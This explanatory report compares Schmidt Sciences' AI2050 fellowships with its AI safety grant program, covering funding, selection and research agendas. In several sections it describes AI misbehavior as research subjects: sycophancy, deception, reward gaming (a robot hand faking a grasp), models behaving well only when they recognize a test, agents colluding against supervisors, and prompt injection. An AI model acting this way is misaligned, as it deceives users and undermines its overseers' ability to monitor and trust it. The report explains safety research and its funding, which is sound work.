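# Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 fellowships and its AI safety science program compared

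## What are the two programs, and why did Schmidt Sciences start a second one?

AI2050 and the Science of Trustworthy AI are two grant programs of Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy Schmidt. AI2050 began in 2022 and awards fellowships to researchers whose work bears on whether artificial intelligence will benefit society by 2050. The Science of Trustworthy AI (the safety program) supports technical research on the risks of advanced AI systems. Schmidt Sciences announced it in February 2025 as AI Safety Science and later renamed it. Some AI2050 fellows worked on safety from the fellowship's first year, so the newer program added to research the Schmidts already funded.

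### The Schmidts' science philanthropy

The couple founded an earlier organization, Schmidt Futures, in 2017, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Schmidt Futures looked for talented people early in their careers and connected them in networks. In 2019, it committed $1 billion to scholarships, mentoring and other help for gifted young people. AI2050 also supports individuals, though many of its fellows are well-established professors.

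Schmidt Sciences grew out of the scientific work of Schmidt Futures and says it was founded in 2024. Eric and Wendy Schmidt named Stuart Feldman as its president and chief scientist in the statement that introduced it. It is a nonprofit subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, according to its *FAQs*, and has five centers: AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and science systems. Both programs belong to the AI and advanced computing center.

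Schmidt Sciences does not accept unsolicited proposals. It either approaches researchers itself or issues a request for proposals, a public call for projects on topics the funder wants studied. The safety program has relied on such calls since at least March 2025, while AI2050 finds its fellows through nominations.

### AI2050

Schmidt Futures launched AI2050 in February 2022. *Ex-Google Eric Schmidt launches $125m fund to back AI research* (2022) appeared in Arab News on February 16. The sum in the headline comes from the Schmidts' own organizations. Schmidt Futures said in its launch release that the couple were committed to funding $125 million over the next five years, and Schmidt Sciences (2024) gave the same amount and period in March 2024, when it named the second group of early-career fellows. The figure is a pledge, and neither announcement divided it by year or subject.

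Only part of the $125 million pledge can count as safety funding, although the EA Forum entry describes it as money for AI safety researchers. Safety was one of several subjects AI2050 covered from the beginning. Schmidt Futures presented the program as support for people working on both the opportunities and the hard problems of AI, and it published a working list of those problems to guide the awards. The first five fellows included Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs a laboratory on the digital economy at Stanford; John Tasioulas, a professor of ethics and legal philosophy at Oxford; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell's project on probabilistic programming, a way of writing software that reasons about uncertainty, aimed to make AI easier to interpret and its safety easier to prove.

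Eric Schmidt and James Manyika conceived AI2050 and have co-chaired it since the launch. Manyika had been an unpaid senior adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019 and was Google's head of technology and society by the time of the launch. City A.M.'s *Former Google boss launches $125m philanthropic fund to tackle AI issues* reported that the two men would make the funding decisions, with Manyika serving in a personal capacity. Manyika was still co-chair, and a senior vice president at Google, when Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced the third group of fellows in December 2024.

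AI2050 takes its name from a thought experiment: "It's 2050. AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society. What happened?" Fellows are to work backward from that outcome to the problems people must have solved, and the opportunities they must have taken, to reach it. The idea came partly from *The Age of AI*, which Eric Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher. Schmidt Futures also credited an issue of the journal *Daedalus* on AI and society that Manyika edited.

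The founders had concerns about AI as well as hopes for it. At the launch, Eric Schmidt recalled that in the early days of social media nobody expected the platforms to disrupt elections, and he concluded that people should prepare for AI's unintended consequences. Wendy Schmidt said that AI would not recognize human ethics and freedoms unless people designed it to.

The couple had backed other AI work before AI2050. In October 2021 they formed the Special Competitive Studies Project, which makes recommendations on American competitiveness in an age of AI. That December they set up a program at Yale on AI and national power, and Schmidt Futures was already supporting the use of AI in climate science, chemistry and brain research.

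AI2050 moved to Schmidt Sciences with the rest of the science work. In its March 2024 announcement, Schmidt Sciences said the program was continuing with the same co-chairs, question and pledge. By the end of that year, Mark Greaves was AI2050's executive director.

### The safety program

Schmidt Sciences announced the second program on February 11, 2025, in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The program's stated goal was to develop sound technical methods for testing and evaluating large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that the models are less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused. Michael Belinsky, a director in Schmidt Sciences' AI and Advanced Computing Institute, led the program.

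Schmidt Sciences justified the program by pointing to three gaps. One was the weakness of existing benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks used to score models. A few months earlier, *SAFE-AI* (2024), a draft research agenda for the program, had described the problem in more detail. Researchers rarely made clear the scientific basis for a safety benchmark, and new models quickly outgrew existing benchmarks. A model might also score well because its training data had included the test questions or something close to them. Schmidt Sciences concluded that there was still no clear way to know whether a language model was safe.

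Another gap was funding, according to Belinsky, who said that philanthropy, commercial laboratories and governments all underfunded the science of AI safety. The launch announcement did not estimate how much was needed or how much others were spending, so this is a funder's judgment about its own field.

The last gap was that university researchers lacked the resources to contribute effectively. Schmidt Sciences adds an economic argument on the program's current page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. The leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but they have less commercial reason to pay for basic safety science than for better products, especially when the benefits are distant or shared by everyone. Schmidt Sciences therefore treats basic safety research as a public good, one that benefits many people but that no single company has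 enough reason to fund, and sees a role for philanthropy in paying academics and nonprofits to do it.

These gaps explain why Schmidt Sciences wanted to fund more safety research, but not why it set up a separate program instead of naming more safety researchers as AI2050 fellows. Schmidt Sciences did not address that choice in the launch announcement. The 2024 draft offers a partial clue. In it, Schmidt Sciences excluded ethics, policy and governance from the new program, calling them hugely important but leaving them to separate grantmaking by itself and others. AI2050 was already supporting philosophers, economists and political scientists. A program restricted to technical questions would have fit poorly in a fellowship that valued work across disciplines, though Schmidt Sciences has not given this as its reason.

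#### The first call for proposals

The launch announcement named 27 winning projects, so Schmidt Sciences must have sought proposals before February 2025. The announcement also promised "additional calls for proposals", which implies at least one earlier call. In the draft agenda from September 2024, when the program was called SAFE-AI (Safety Assurance through Fundamental Science in Emerging AI), Schmidt Sciences encouraged "proposers" to think about how they might correct the safety problems that their tests uncovered. Schmidt Sciences was therefore either receiving proposals or preparing to ask for them by the autumn of 2024. No public text of the first call has been found, and it may have gone only to invited researchers.

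The earliest call with a firm public date, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm*, opened on March 13, 2025, a month after the launch. Schmidt Sciences asked for projects on inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering a question, for example to write out long reasoning.

#### From AI Safety Science to the Science of Trustworthy AI

The new name appeared between the summer of 2025 and February 2026. Schmidt Sciences still used "AI Safety Science" on July 30, 2025, when it announced that it was joining an international alignment research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). Its *2025 Impact Report* listed the start of "a Science of Trustworthy AI program" among the organization's milestones. A call for proposals under the new name opened on February 18, 2026, according to Granted AI's *Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*, an entry in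 a commercial grant directory.

This was only a change of name, since Schmidt Sciences lists the 27 original projects on the renamed program's page. It gave no reason for the change on that page, in the impact report or in the 2026 call. It still uses the word "safety" in the title of one of the two research agendas on the page, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

The aim had meanwhile widened. In September 2024 Schmidt Sciences did not plan to fund work on new methods for making models safer, which it expected to matter more in later stages. By March 2025 the stated goal covered "testing, evaluating, and improving" the safety of language models. The 2026 call asked for research that helps people to "understand, predict, and control risks from frontier AI systems" while allowing the trustworthy deployment of those systems. Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose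 AI systems of their time, so the term covers different systems from year to year and does not limit the program to language models as the original goal did.

The newer aim centers on misalignment, a gap between what an AI system reliably steers toward and what its developers or users intended. In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research agenda for the 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences identifies a system's goal by its behavior, as whatever the system keeps steering toward when conditions change or the pressure on it rises. A system can have such a goal without making plans, because simple rules of thumb learned in training may produce the same steady behavior.

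Schmidt Sciences distinguishes two causes of misalignment:

- Misspecification: the objective that developers set in training does not capture what they really want. A company might reward a chatbot for answers that users like, for instance, when it wants answers that are true.
- Underspecification: many different ways of behaving would satisfy the objective during training, and the system learns one that goes wrong in new conditions.

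The two often occur together. Schmidt Sciences says deployed systems already show misalignment in the form of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deceptive behavior and exploiting loopholes in a task.

### How the programs are related

AI2050 is organized around the question of what had to go right in a future where AI has gone well, while the safety program focuses on how powerful systems could fail and how scientists can understand, predict and control those failures. Eric Schmidt's remarks about the two programs differed in the same way. When he announced new AI2050 fellows in December 2024, he said that the benefits of AI could far outweigh the challenges but that realizing them would take thoughtful action. Two months later, at the launch of the safety program, he spoke of the risk that AI systems would act against human values and interests, and said that this was not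 inevitable. The two aims are compatible, and an AI2050 fellow who works on preventing such failures is pursuing both.

Schmidt Sciences runs the two programs side by side. In spring 2025, it listed AI2050 and AI Safety Science as separate programs on its *AI & Advanced Computing* page, along with others on the humanities, work and scientific discovery. The staff overlapped. Schmidt Sciences lists Belinsky, who headed the safety program at its launch, as an adviser on AI2050's team page, and Ryan Gajarawala, who took questions about the March 2025 safety call, as an AI2050 associate. By July 2025, Greaves, the executive director of AI2050, held the same title for all of AI and advanced computing. Schmidt Sciences also filed the $10 million in safety awards under "AI2050 News" on the AI2050 home page, dated February 18, 2025, so a reader could easily mistake them for AI2050 grants and count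 the money twice when adding up the two programs' spending.

The AI2050 fellowship has continued since the safety program began, and Schmidt Sciences did not describe the safety program as its successor in the launch announcement, on the programs' pages or in the 2026 call. ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, reported that the 2026 group of AI2050 fellows had 28 members, six senior and 22 early-career. On October 14, five months after proposals for the safety program's 2026 call were due, Kohlhaas (2026) reported in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* that three of the fellows are at Carnegie Mellon University.

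## How does each program choose researchers, and what does it give them?

Researchers can be considered for an AI2050 fellowship only if someone nominates them. In 2026, the safety program held an open call for project proposals from researchers anywhere in the world. The programs differ less after that first step, because AI2050 also considers a research proposal and both pay for a few years of work.

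### AI2050 fellowships

AI2050 selects both Senior Fellows and Early Career Fellows through a closed nominations process, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, which does not say who may nominate. When AI2050 began, Schmidt Futures promised more information about its "nomination approach" and planned a group of experts to support the program. The first people it invited to the group had worked on the hard problems list or written for the *Daedalus* issue on AI. It is unclear whether the group's members nominate fellows.

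Schmidt Sciences describes some of the later steps in a job advertisement, *Associate, AI2050*. Staff assess candidates and their proposals, run background checks and coordinate an expert review. Schmidt Sciences does not say in the advertisement whether the two co-chairs still make the final funding decisions.

Schmidt Sciences said in 2024 that it chooses Senior Fellows for their past contributions to their fields. Early Career Fellows hold postdoctoral or pre-tenure positions. Schmidt Sciences usually sets aside five senior and 15 early-career awards a year and adds more when the candidates are unusually strong. In 2025 it named seven Senior Fellows and 21 Early Career Fellows.

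Some early-career fellows work outside universities. Dan Hendrycks, a 2023 fellow, is executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Adam Gleave, a 2025 fellow, runs the safety research organization FAR.AI. Gleave's award supports a project on finding and removing hidden behaviors in AI models, according to FAR.AI's *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025). Schmidt Sciences also describes the senior awards as money for specific projects.

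The published limit for each Early Career Fellow was $300,000 over two years. It was the same for the first group, which Schmidt Futures (2022) announced in November 2022, and the 2023 group, which Schmidt Sciences named in March 2024. The seven Senior Fellows of 2023 shared up to $7 million, but Schmidt Futures gave no limit for each fellow. Their projects also ran for two years, according to Peltz's *Anima Anandkumar and Fei-Fei Li Named AI2050 Senior Fellows*.

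AI2050 still funded its 2024 fellows for two years. The 2025 fellows received three years of funding, as reported in the Simons Foundation's *CCA Senior Research Scientist Shirley Ho Named an AI2050 Senior Fellow* (2025), and so did the 2026 fellows, according to Kohlhaas. Schmidt Sciences announced only a total for the 2024 group, and the universities that reported on the next two groups also gave only totals, so the current maximum award per fellow is unclear.

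Fellows get help besides the main award. They meet once a year to present their findings, and Schmidt Sciences offers to connect early-career fellows with people who can help them advance their research and make it better known. Fellows can apply for extra money to work with one another, according to Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025). Kohlhaas adds that the 2026 fellows may also receive extra money for computing. AI2050 staff keep in touch with fellows during the award to follow their progress and decide whether they need more support. In return, Schmidt Sciences expects fellows to publish their work and make it open-source.

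### The safety program's 2026 call

Researchers had from February 18 to May 17, 2026, to send proposals to the safety program. Schmidt Sciences accepted them from individuals, teams and institutions in any country, including universities, national laboratories and nonprofit research organizations. It offered two sizes of grant, each lasting one to three years:

- Tier 1: up to $1 million.
- Tier 2: from $1 million to $5 million or more.

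Applicants could enter both tiers and submit several proposals to each. Schmidt Sciences expected to make awards in both but was most interested in ambitious Tier 2 projects that could change what researchers believe is possible in understanding, measuring or controlling AI risks.

Staff and external reviewers were to judge every proposal on six criteria:

- Fit with the research agenda: the project engages with the purpose behind the agenda's questions. It need not match any of them word for word.
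- Scientific quality: the methods are sound and can produce findings that apply beyond the cases studied.
- Potential impact: success would advance the science, and there is a plausible argument that it would reduce the risks of frontier AI systems.
- Feasibility: the work suits the budget and the time available.
- Team: the researchers have the right expertise and enough time.
- Cost-effectiveness: the budget is reasonable for what the team plans to do.

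Tier 2 proposals had to meet a higher standard, and Schmidt Sciences gave priority to those that were a main focus of the lead investigator's work. In both tiers, it preferred proposals that involved several investigators and laboratories. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI*, a summary for the university's researchers, describes collaboration as recommended but not required. Schmidt Sciences was also considering grouping projects on the oversight of AI systems more capable than people, to speed up experiments.

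Indirect costs, the part of a grant that goes to a university's overheads, could not exceed 10%. The cap leaves more of the money for research, but a university with higher overheads has to cover the rest from other funds.

Applicants could ask for money to buy computing or for time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. Schmidt Sciences also offered software engineers through its Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, workshops with other grantees, and API credits, which pay for researchers' software to send requests to leading AI companies' models. Grantees in the first safety round had computing from the Center for AI Safety and API access from OpenAI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*.

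Schmidt Sciences told applicants that proposals commonly fail because they lack a central focus, offer a new benchmark or tool without a credible argument that it measures what it should, or include plans to "explore" a subject without naming experiments and baselines. A proposal is also weak if applicants don't explain what success would change and what they would learn from failure.

Schmidt Sciences planned to tell applicants its decisions in the summer of 2026. Its *News and Updates* list showed no awards from the call as of October 1, so it is too early to see how reviewers applied the criteria.

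#### After the award

The 2026 call contains little about how grantees receive the money or change their plans. Schmidt Sciences gave more detail for another 2026 call that it manages for a group of funders, on the risks of many AI agents interacting. Its answers to applicants appear in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

Schmidt Sciences says it funds large multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts or grants. Each year, the team reports its progress toward the goals in its proposal. Later payments depend partly on that progress and are not guaranteed. Schmidt Sciences can pay in advance if a university must have several years of money in hand before it hires a postdoctoral researcher. It considers extensions without extra money case by case.

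Within those limits, teams can spend the money on students, staff, meetings, equipment and cloud computing. They normally keep the rights to what they invent. Schmidt Sciences says it usually pays large projects yearly, so the safety program's larger grants are probably paid that way too. The other terms may differ between the two calls.

### An invented example

Suppose an assistant professor wants to know whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can check those steps for signs of trouble. This check is of little use if the steps sound plausible but played no part in producing the answer.

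She plans to give a model exam questions, some with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. She and her experiment are imaginary, but Schmidt Sciences does ask in its 2026 research agenda when a model's written reasoning is informative enough for people to rely on it for monitoring.

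A researcher needs a nomination to be considered for AI2050. She can publish and talk about her work, but she does not know who the nominators are. If she is nominated, staff and expert reviewers will consider both her and her proposal, which must address at least one of AI2050's hard problems. If selected, she would receive three years of funding, a place at the annual meeting and a chance of extra money to work with another fellow. She could not count on a particular sum, but an award on the 2023 terms would be at most $300,000.

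She could have applied to the safety program on her own initiative by submitting a proposal before the May deadline. She might have asked for $600,000 over two years in Tier 1, to pay a postdoctoral researcher, two doctoral students and the cost of running the models. If the cap on indirect costs applies to the whole award, as it does in the multi-agent call, no more than $60,000 could go to those costs. A partner from another laboratory, perhaps one who studies models' internal computations, would have improved her chances.

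The reviewers would have looked closely at the experiment, because a planted hint is artificial and a model that reports it faithfully might still leave out other influences on its answers. She would have needed evidence that results from the hint test predict how models behave in ordinary use. She would also have had to name the models and comparisons in advance and explain what a negative result would mean.

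Suppose that after a year she finds that the models recognize the test, and she wants to study their internal computations instead. If her safety grant followed the terms of the multi-agent call, she could probably move money from computing to staff. Changing her research question would be riskier, because the second year's payment would depend partly on her progress toward the original goals. She would have to persuade Schmidt Sciences that the new work still served those goals.

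Her freedom as an AI2050 fellow is harder to judge. Schmidt Sciences' public pages on the fellowship contain no rules for changing a project. In 2023 Schmidt Futures told Senior Fellows that they might be eligible for more support "as their research agenda further develops", which suggests that it expected their plans to evolve, but it did not promise that they could switch to a different project.

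### Funding people or funding projects

Good researchers often learn halfway through a project that a different question is more promising, and a funder that supports people rather than projects can trust them to pursue it. Funding projects is useful when a funder needs answers to particular questions, because a talented researcher who is free to choose may work on something else. Project calls with published criteria also give a chance to researchers whom no nominator knows.

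The best-known evidence comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), in which the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared American life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished ones funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI appoints scientists for several years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants usually support a defined project and have shorter review cycles.

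The HHMI investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved further into new subjects. They also had more papers that did poorly by the standard of their earlier work, as one would expect of people taking larger risks. The economists compared them with winners of prestigious early-career prizes to make the groups as alike as possible, but HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and its selectors may have spotted promise that does not show up in a publication record.

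This result supports AI2050's approach only weakly. HHMI appointments are renewable and last longer than AI2050's two or three years, while AI2050 ties its awards to projects and does not advertise renewal. An Early Career Fellow with a few hundred thousand dollars has much less room to fail and start again than an HHMI investigator. AI research also differs from biology because a new model can make an experiment out of date within months. This makes the freedom to change plans more valuable, but it also makes a study of biologists a weaker guide to how long an AI award should last.

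The safety program is also quite different from the NIH. A Tier 2 grant can be many times larger than an early AI2050 award, and Schmidt Sciences asks for ambitious work that might fail. The HHMI study mainly supports giving researchers time, patience and freedom to change course, which a funder can do whether it calls its awards fellowships or grants. By that reasoning, the safety program's grantees would benefit more from secure funding for the whole project than from the title of fellow. The argument for keeping the program's project format is that Schmidt Sciences wants progress on specific safety questions, which AI2050's much broader list of problems cannot ensure.

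### Ties to AI companies

People and companies from the AI industry take part in both programs. Manyika, the AI2050 co-chair, was a senior vice president at Google when Schmidt Sciences named the 2025 fellows, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI provided API access in the first safety round. Zico Kolter, a grantee in that round who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, was on OpenAI's board when the university announced his award. His project is about why an attack designed for one AI model often works on others, and his earlier research showed how to get around the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

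Google also helps fund the multi-agent call. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its charitable arm, Google.org, are two of the five funders. The others are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA. The funder that pays for a project may add its own conditions to the award. One selection criterion is that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem without philanthropic money.

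These ties do not show that a company influenced any award. The published criticism of Eric Schmidt's AI interests is mostly about his work for the US government, where he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence from 2018 to 2021. In *Playing Both Sides*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, wrote that his financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far more than the other commissioners', and objected that the government withheld all of it from the public.

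Schmidt invested directly in several AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, according to a CNBC report that Newsio republished. An ethics expert told CNBC that this was a conflict of interest. CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken ethics rules or the law. It also noted that the commission was an outside advisory group that included other technology executives by design.

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, raised the same conflict and added that Schmidt had sought business ties with China's AI industry while warning American officials about it. Schmidt Futures did not respond to the group's request for comment, and the Schmidts' Special Competitive Studies Project declined to comment.

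## What research does each program pay for, and where do they overlap?

AI2050 pays for research on ten broad problems, only two of which are mainly about making AI systems safe. The safety program pays only for technical safety research. It began by funding better tests for language models and now also covers why models misbehave, how to change what they learn, and how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves. The programs overlap most in research on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. At least three researchers have received awards from both programs.

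### AI2050's ten hard problems

Manyika (2023), in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, phrased each problem as something people will have "solved" by 2050. He used the word loosely, so that dramatic progress counts, and so does staying well ahead of a problem as AI advances. He put the problems into four groups: capabilities, impact, responsibility, and the joint evolution of AI and society. None of the groups is devoted to safety. By subject, the problems divide roughly as follows:

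| | Problem | Some of Manyika's examples | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overcome the scientific limits of current AI | Generalization, causal reasoning, new kinds of computer | Capability |
| 2 | Make AI reliable and secure enough to earn public trust | Factual errors, bias, privacy, security | Safety |
| 3 | Keep increasingly powerful AI under control and aligned with people | Wrongly specified goals, self-improving systems, catastrophic risks | Safety and alignment |
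| 4 | Use AI on humanity's greatest challenges | Health, climate, mathematics, space | Science |
| 5 | Handle AI's economic effects | Future of work, competition, inclusion | Economy |
| 6 | Let more people and countries take part in AI | Research resources, fair access to benefits | Access |
| 7 | Develop and deploy AI responsibly | Publication, open-source release, differences between cultures | Responsible use |
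| 8 | Manage misuse and rivalry between countries and companies | Autonomous weapons, development races, AI treaties | Governance, including safety |
| 9 | Help institutions keep up with AI | Regulation, education, leaders' understanding of AI | Governance |
| 10 | Work out what it means to be human in the age of AI | Purpose in a world without economic striving | Philosophy |

Problems 2 and 3 are the technical safety items. *Ten Hard Problems*, a summary of a paper about the list, distinguishes them by how competent the system is. Problem 2 concerns harm from systems that do their job badly, such as a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a drug. Problem 3 concerns systems that are good at pursuing a goal people did not intend. One example in the summary is a robot hand at OpenAI that earned its reward by learning to look as if it were grasping a ball.

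The safety program covers most of problem 3 but only part of problem 2. In its 2026 research agenda, Schmidt Sciences excludes work on fairness and bias unless that work helps answer the agenda's questions. It also excludes policy and governance, which rules out most of problem 8, even though that problem includes the danger that developers will neglect safety while racing each other.

Problem 1 is about capability, but some of the research on it is also useful for safety. For instance, Schmidt Sciences wants to know when causal reasoning makes a model more reliable in new conditions and when it only makes the model better at getting around restrictions. An AI2050 fellow who studies causal reasoning could therefore contribute to safety without working on a safety problem.

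### The safety program's first projects

The safety program began with a narrower subject, testing language models and agents built on them. In its draft agenda of September 2024, Schmidt Sciences asked how much confidence a safety test can justify and whether results from small models apply to larger ones. It also asked how to automate testing, since AI systems are too varied and change too quickly to test them all by hand. It planned to pay for new benchmarks on weaknesses that keep language models out of fields such as education and healthcare.

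Schmidt Sciences lists the 27 projects it announced in February 2025 by title, without their investigators or findings. Many match the draft closely. Two are about contamination, where test questions turn up in a model's training data, and another is a toolkit for building benchmarks. Twelve of the titles mention agents.

One of the agent projects, *Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents*, takes its name from an engineering term for a system that works 99.999% of the time. Agents need a very high success rate because their errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.999% per step, it would finish about 99.9% of the time.

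Other projects went beyond the draft. Schmidt Sciences had not planned to fund new methods for making models safer or research on catastrophic risks, and it counted models' cybersecurity capabilities among those risks. But the 27 projects include one on defenses against prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or document that an AI system reads), one on eliminating harmful capabilities, and one on benchmarks for agents and cybersecurity. Schmidt Sciences had said it would revisit its exclusions, and it seems to have applied them loosely from the start.

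#### The 2025 call on inference-time compute

The next call was about models that use extra computation to reason before they answer. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $500,000 each for projects lasting 12 to 18 months. Applicants first described the most critical safety challenge or opportunity in 500 words, and Schmidt Sciences invited some of them to submit full proposals. It wanted teams that could start quickly, because reasoning models were new and researchers knew little about how they might fail.

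In this call, Schmidt Sciences accepted projects that investigated the technique's risks and projects that tried to use it to make models safer. A model that reasons at length may find new ways to exploit its instructions or rewards, but it can also use the extra steps to check whether an action is safe.

Schmidt Sciences lists 19 projects on inference-time compute. At least five are about whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, reflects how it reached its answer. One of the five is titled *Will Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Significantly Improve Safety?*

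Another project studies "Hawthorne effects" in reasoning models. The term comes from research on factory workers and describes people changing their behavior because they know someone is studying them. A model that recognizes a safety test might behave well during the test and worse afterward, so good scores become less informative as models get better at recognizing tests.

### The 2026 research agenda

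Schmidt Sciences widened the program again in its 2026 research agenda. It wants researchers to explain and predict misalignment, develop measurements and corrections that still work in new conditions, and find ways to oversee very capable or interacting AI systems. The agenda shows what Schmidt Sciences wants to fund but isn't evidence of what it has funded.

#### Explaining and predicting misalignment

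Many of the failures in the agenda appear under distribution shift, when a system operates in conditions unlike those in its training. Suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot on short, polite conversations and rewards it when customers leave satisfied. The chatbot always follows the refund policy in training, because no customer asks for anything the policy forbids. After deployment, a furious customer argues with it for an hour, and it promises him a refund he is not entitled to. The chatbot had learned to please customers, which in training led to the same behavior as following the policy.

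Schmidt Sciences asks how researchers can tell such a failure from confusion. The two need different remedies. A confused chatbot may need a clearer statement of the policy, but one that has learned to please customers may interpret the policy correctly and still break it.

The AI safety science program also seeks research on what determines the outcome when a training objective is underspecified. Researchers might look for the answer in the model's internal computations or in the choice and order of its training data. Another question is what causes emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones.

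The forecasting part of this aim covers warning signs that researchers can measure before a system fails in use. One approach is to chart how a risky property, such as how long a model can work without help, changes as developers make models larger or give them more inference-time compute. A smooth trend would help developers prepare for the next model. If dangerous abilities appear suddenly, trends from earlier models will be a poor guide, and Schmidt Sciences asks when such jumps occur.

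#### Measurements and corrections that last

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Testing a model's honesty by counting its true answers to trivia questions, for example, would measure its knowledge instead. A model that knew a lot would score well even if it misled people whenever that earned it a reward, while a more honest model that knew less would score worse.

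Schmidt Sciences also wants tests that predict how a model will behave in real settings such as hospitals and schools, and that remain useful after developers start training models to pass them. It asks how to estimate the chance of failures too rare to show up in testing. If a model gave dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations would have only about a 1% chance of catching it, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would average about 100 such cases.

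Researchers can check some of these methods on model organisms, which are AI models they have deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. Because they know the fault, they can see whether a method finds it. But a fault created on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

Schmidt Sciences says existing training methods often improve a model's behavior in familiar situations without changing what drives it. The agenda's questions about interventions include whether changing a model's internal computations works better than rewarding good answers, and whether rewarding sound reasoning steps improves behavior or only produces reasoning that looks good to the people checking it.

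The 2026 agenda does not cover filters that block dangerous requests or answers. These filters can protect the public, but they don't change the underlying model.

#### Overseeing capable and interacting systems

Amplified oversight is a family of methods that use AI systems, or a more careful division of the work, to help a less capable supervisor judge a more capable system. Suppose a woman who cannot read Japanese needs to know whether an AI system has translated a contract correctly. She could ask a second system to point out the sentence most likely to be wrong and explain why, then check that sentence with a dictionary, which she could do without being able to translate the whole contract.

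The method fails if the two systems make the same mistake or if the second is persuasive but wrong. Schmidt Sciences says most research on amplified oversight has been theoretical and that models are now capable enough for researchers to test it in practice. It is interested in oversight during training, when a supervisor's judgments shape what a model learns, and after release, when the supervisor has to limit what the model does.

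The same part of the agenda covers groups of AI agents. A group may cause harm even if each agent behaves acceptably on its own, for example by colluding against their supervisors or passing errors to one another. Schmidt Sciences wants ways to detect these problems, and technical means of verifying an agent's identity and whom it works for. It also supports this research through the separate multi-agent call.

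### The interpretability pilot

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences also started a pilot program in interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, so it did not accept projects exclusively about interpretability in its main safety call. The pilot is about deceptive behavior, such as a model knowingly giving a user misleading advice.

The word "knowingly" is why a developer might want to look inside the model. A false answer may read the same whether the model is mistaken or deceiving the user. If the model's internal activity indicates that it has the correct information, a false answer is more likely to be deceptive. This inference is still uncertain, because a model may store a fact without using it in a particular answer.

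Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years. Researchers could propose ways to detect deception or to steer a model toward the truth by intervening in its reasoning, or practical uses of either. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* adds that proposals on any relevant technical method were welcome.

According to *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*, successful tools would have to work in realistic uses as well as on academic benchmarks, and Schmidt Sciences might invest much more if the pilot showed real progress. One of the 27 original safety projects already involved eliciting and testing for deception. The pilot adds an emphasis on finding the causes of deception inside the model and removing them.

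### How much of AI2050 is safety research?

Several 2026 AI2050 fellows have projects that would fit the safety program's agenda. According to ELLIS, Francis Bach, a Senior Fellow at the French research institute Inria, will develop a system for auditing the actions of AI systems from outside. It will compare an AI system's behavior with explicit safety limits, then assess whether the evidence supports an action or whether the AI system needs more information or should leave the decision to someone else.

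Sahar Abdelnabi, an Early Career Fellow in Tübingen, Germany, studies the danger of AI agents trusting one another too much. An agent that accepts whatever another agent tells it could give away private data or follow an attacker's instructions. She plans to combine several defenses, including limits built into the system and training that helps agents judge when to trust. Maksym Andriushchenko, also in Tübingen, will work on measuring AI's capabilities and risks.

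Two of the Carnegie Mellon fellows also work on safety. Kohlhaas reports that Andrea Bajcsy will develop methods for steering robots that run on general-purpose AI models, so that the robots can predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help. Daniel Fried will study how agents in a team can check one another's commitments, and how people can follow those checks.

Many other fellows work on science or on AI's capabilities. Chris Maddison's project addresses the shortage of data in drug discovery (University of Toronto, *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*). Alexander Tong works on AI for molecules. Akari Asai, the third Carnegie Mellon fellow, studies agents that assist scientific research. Bernhard Schölkopf is building models that learn about cause and effect by acting and experimenting. At MIT, Sendhil Mullainathan wants to turn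 patterns that AI detects into theories scientists can test, and Alex Damian studies how to train models effectively (Moore and Halpern, 2026, *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*).

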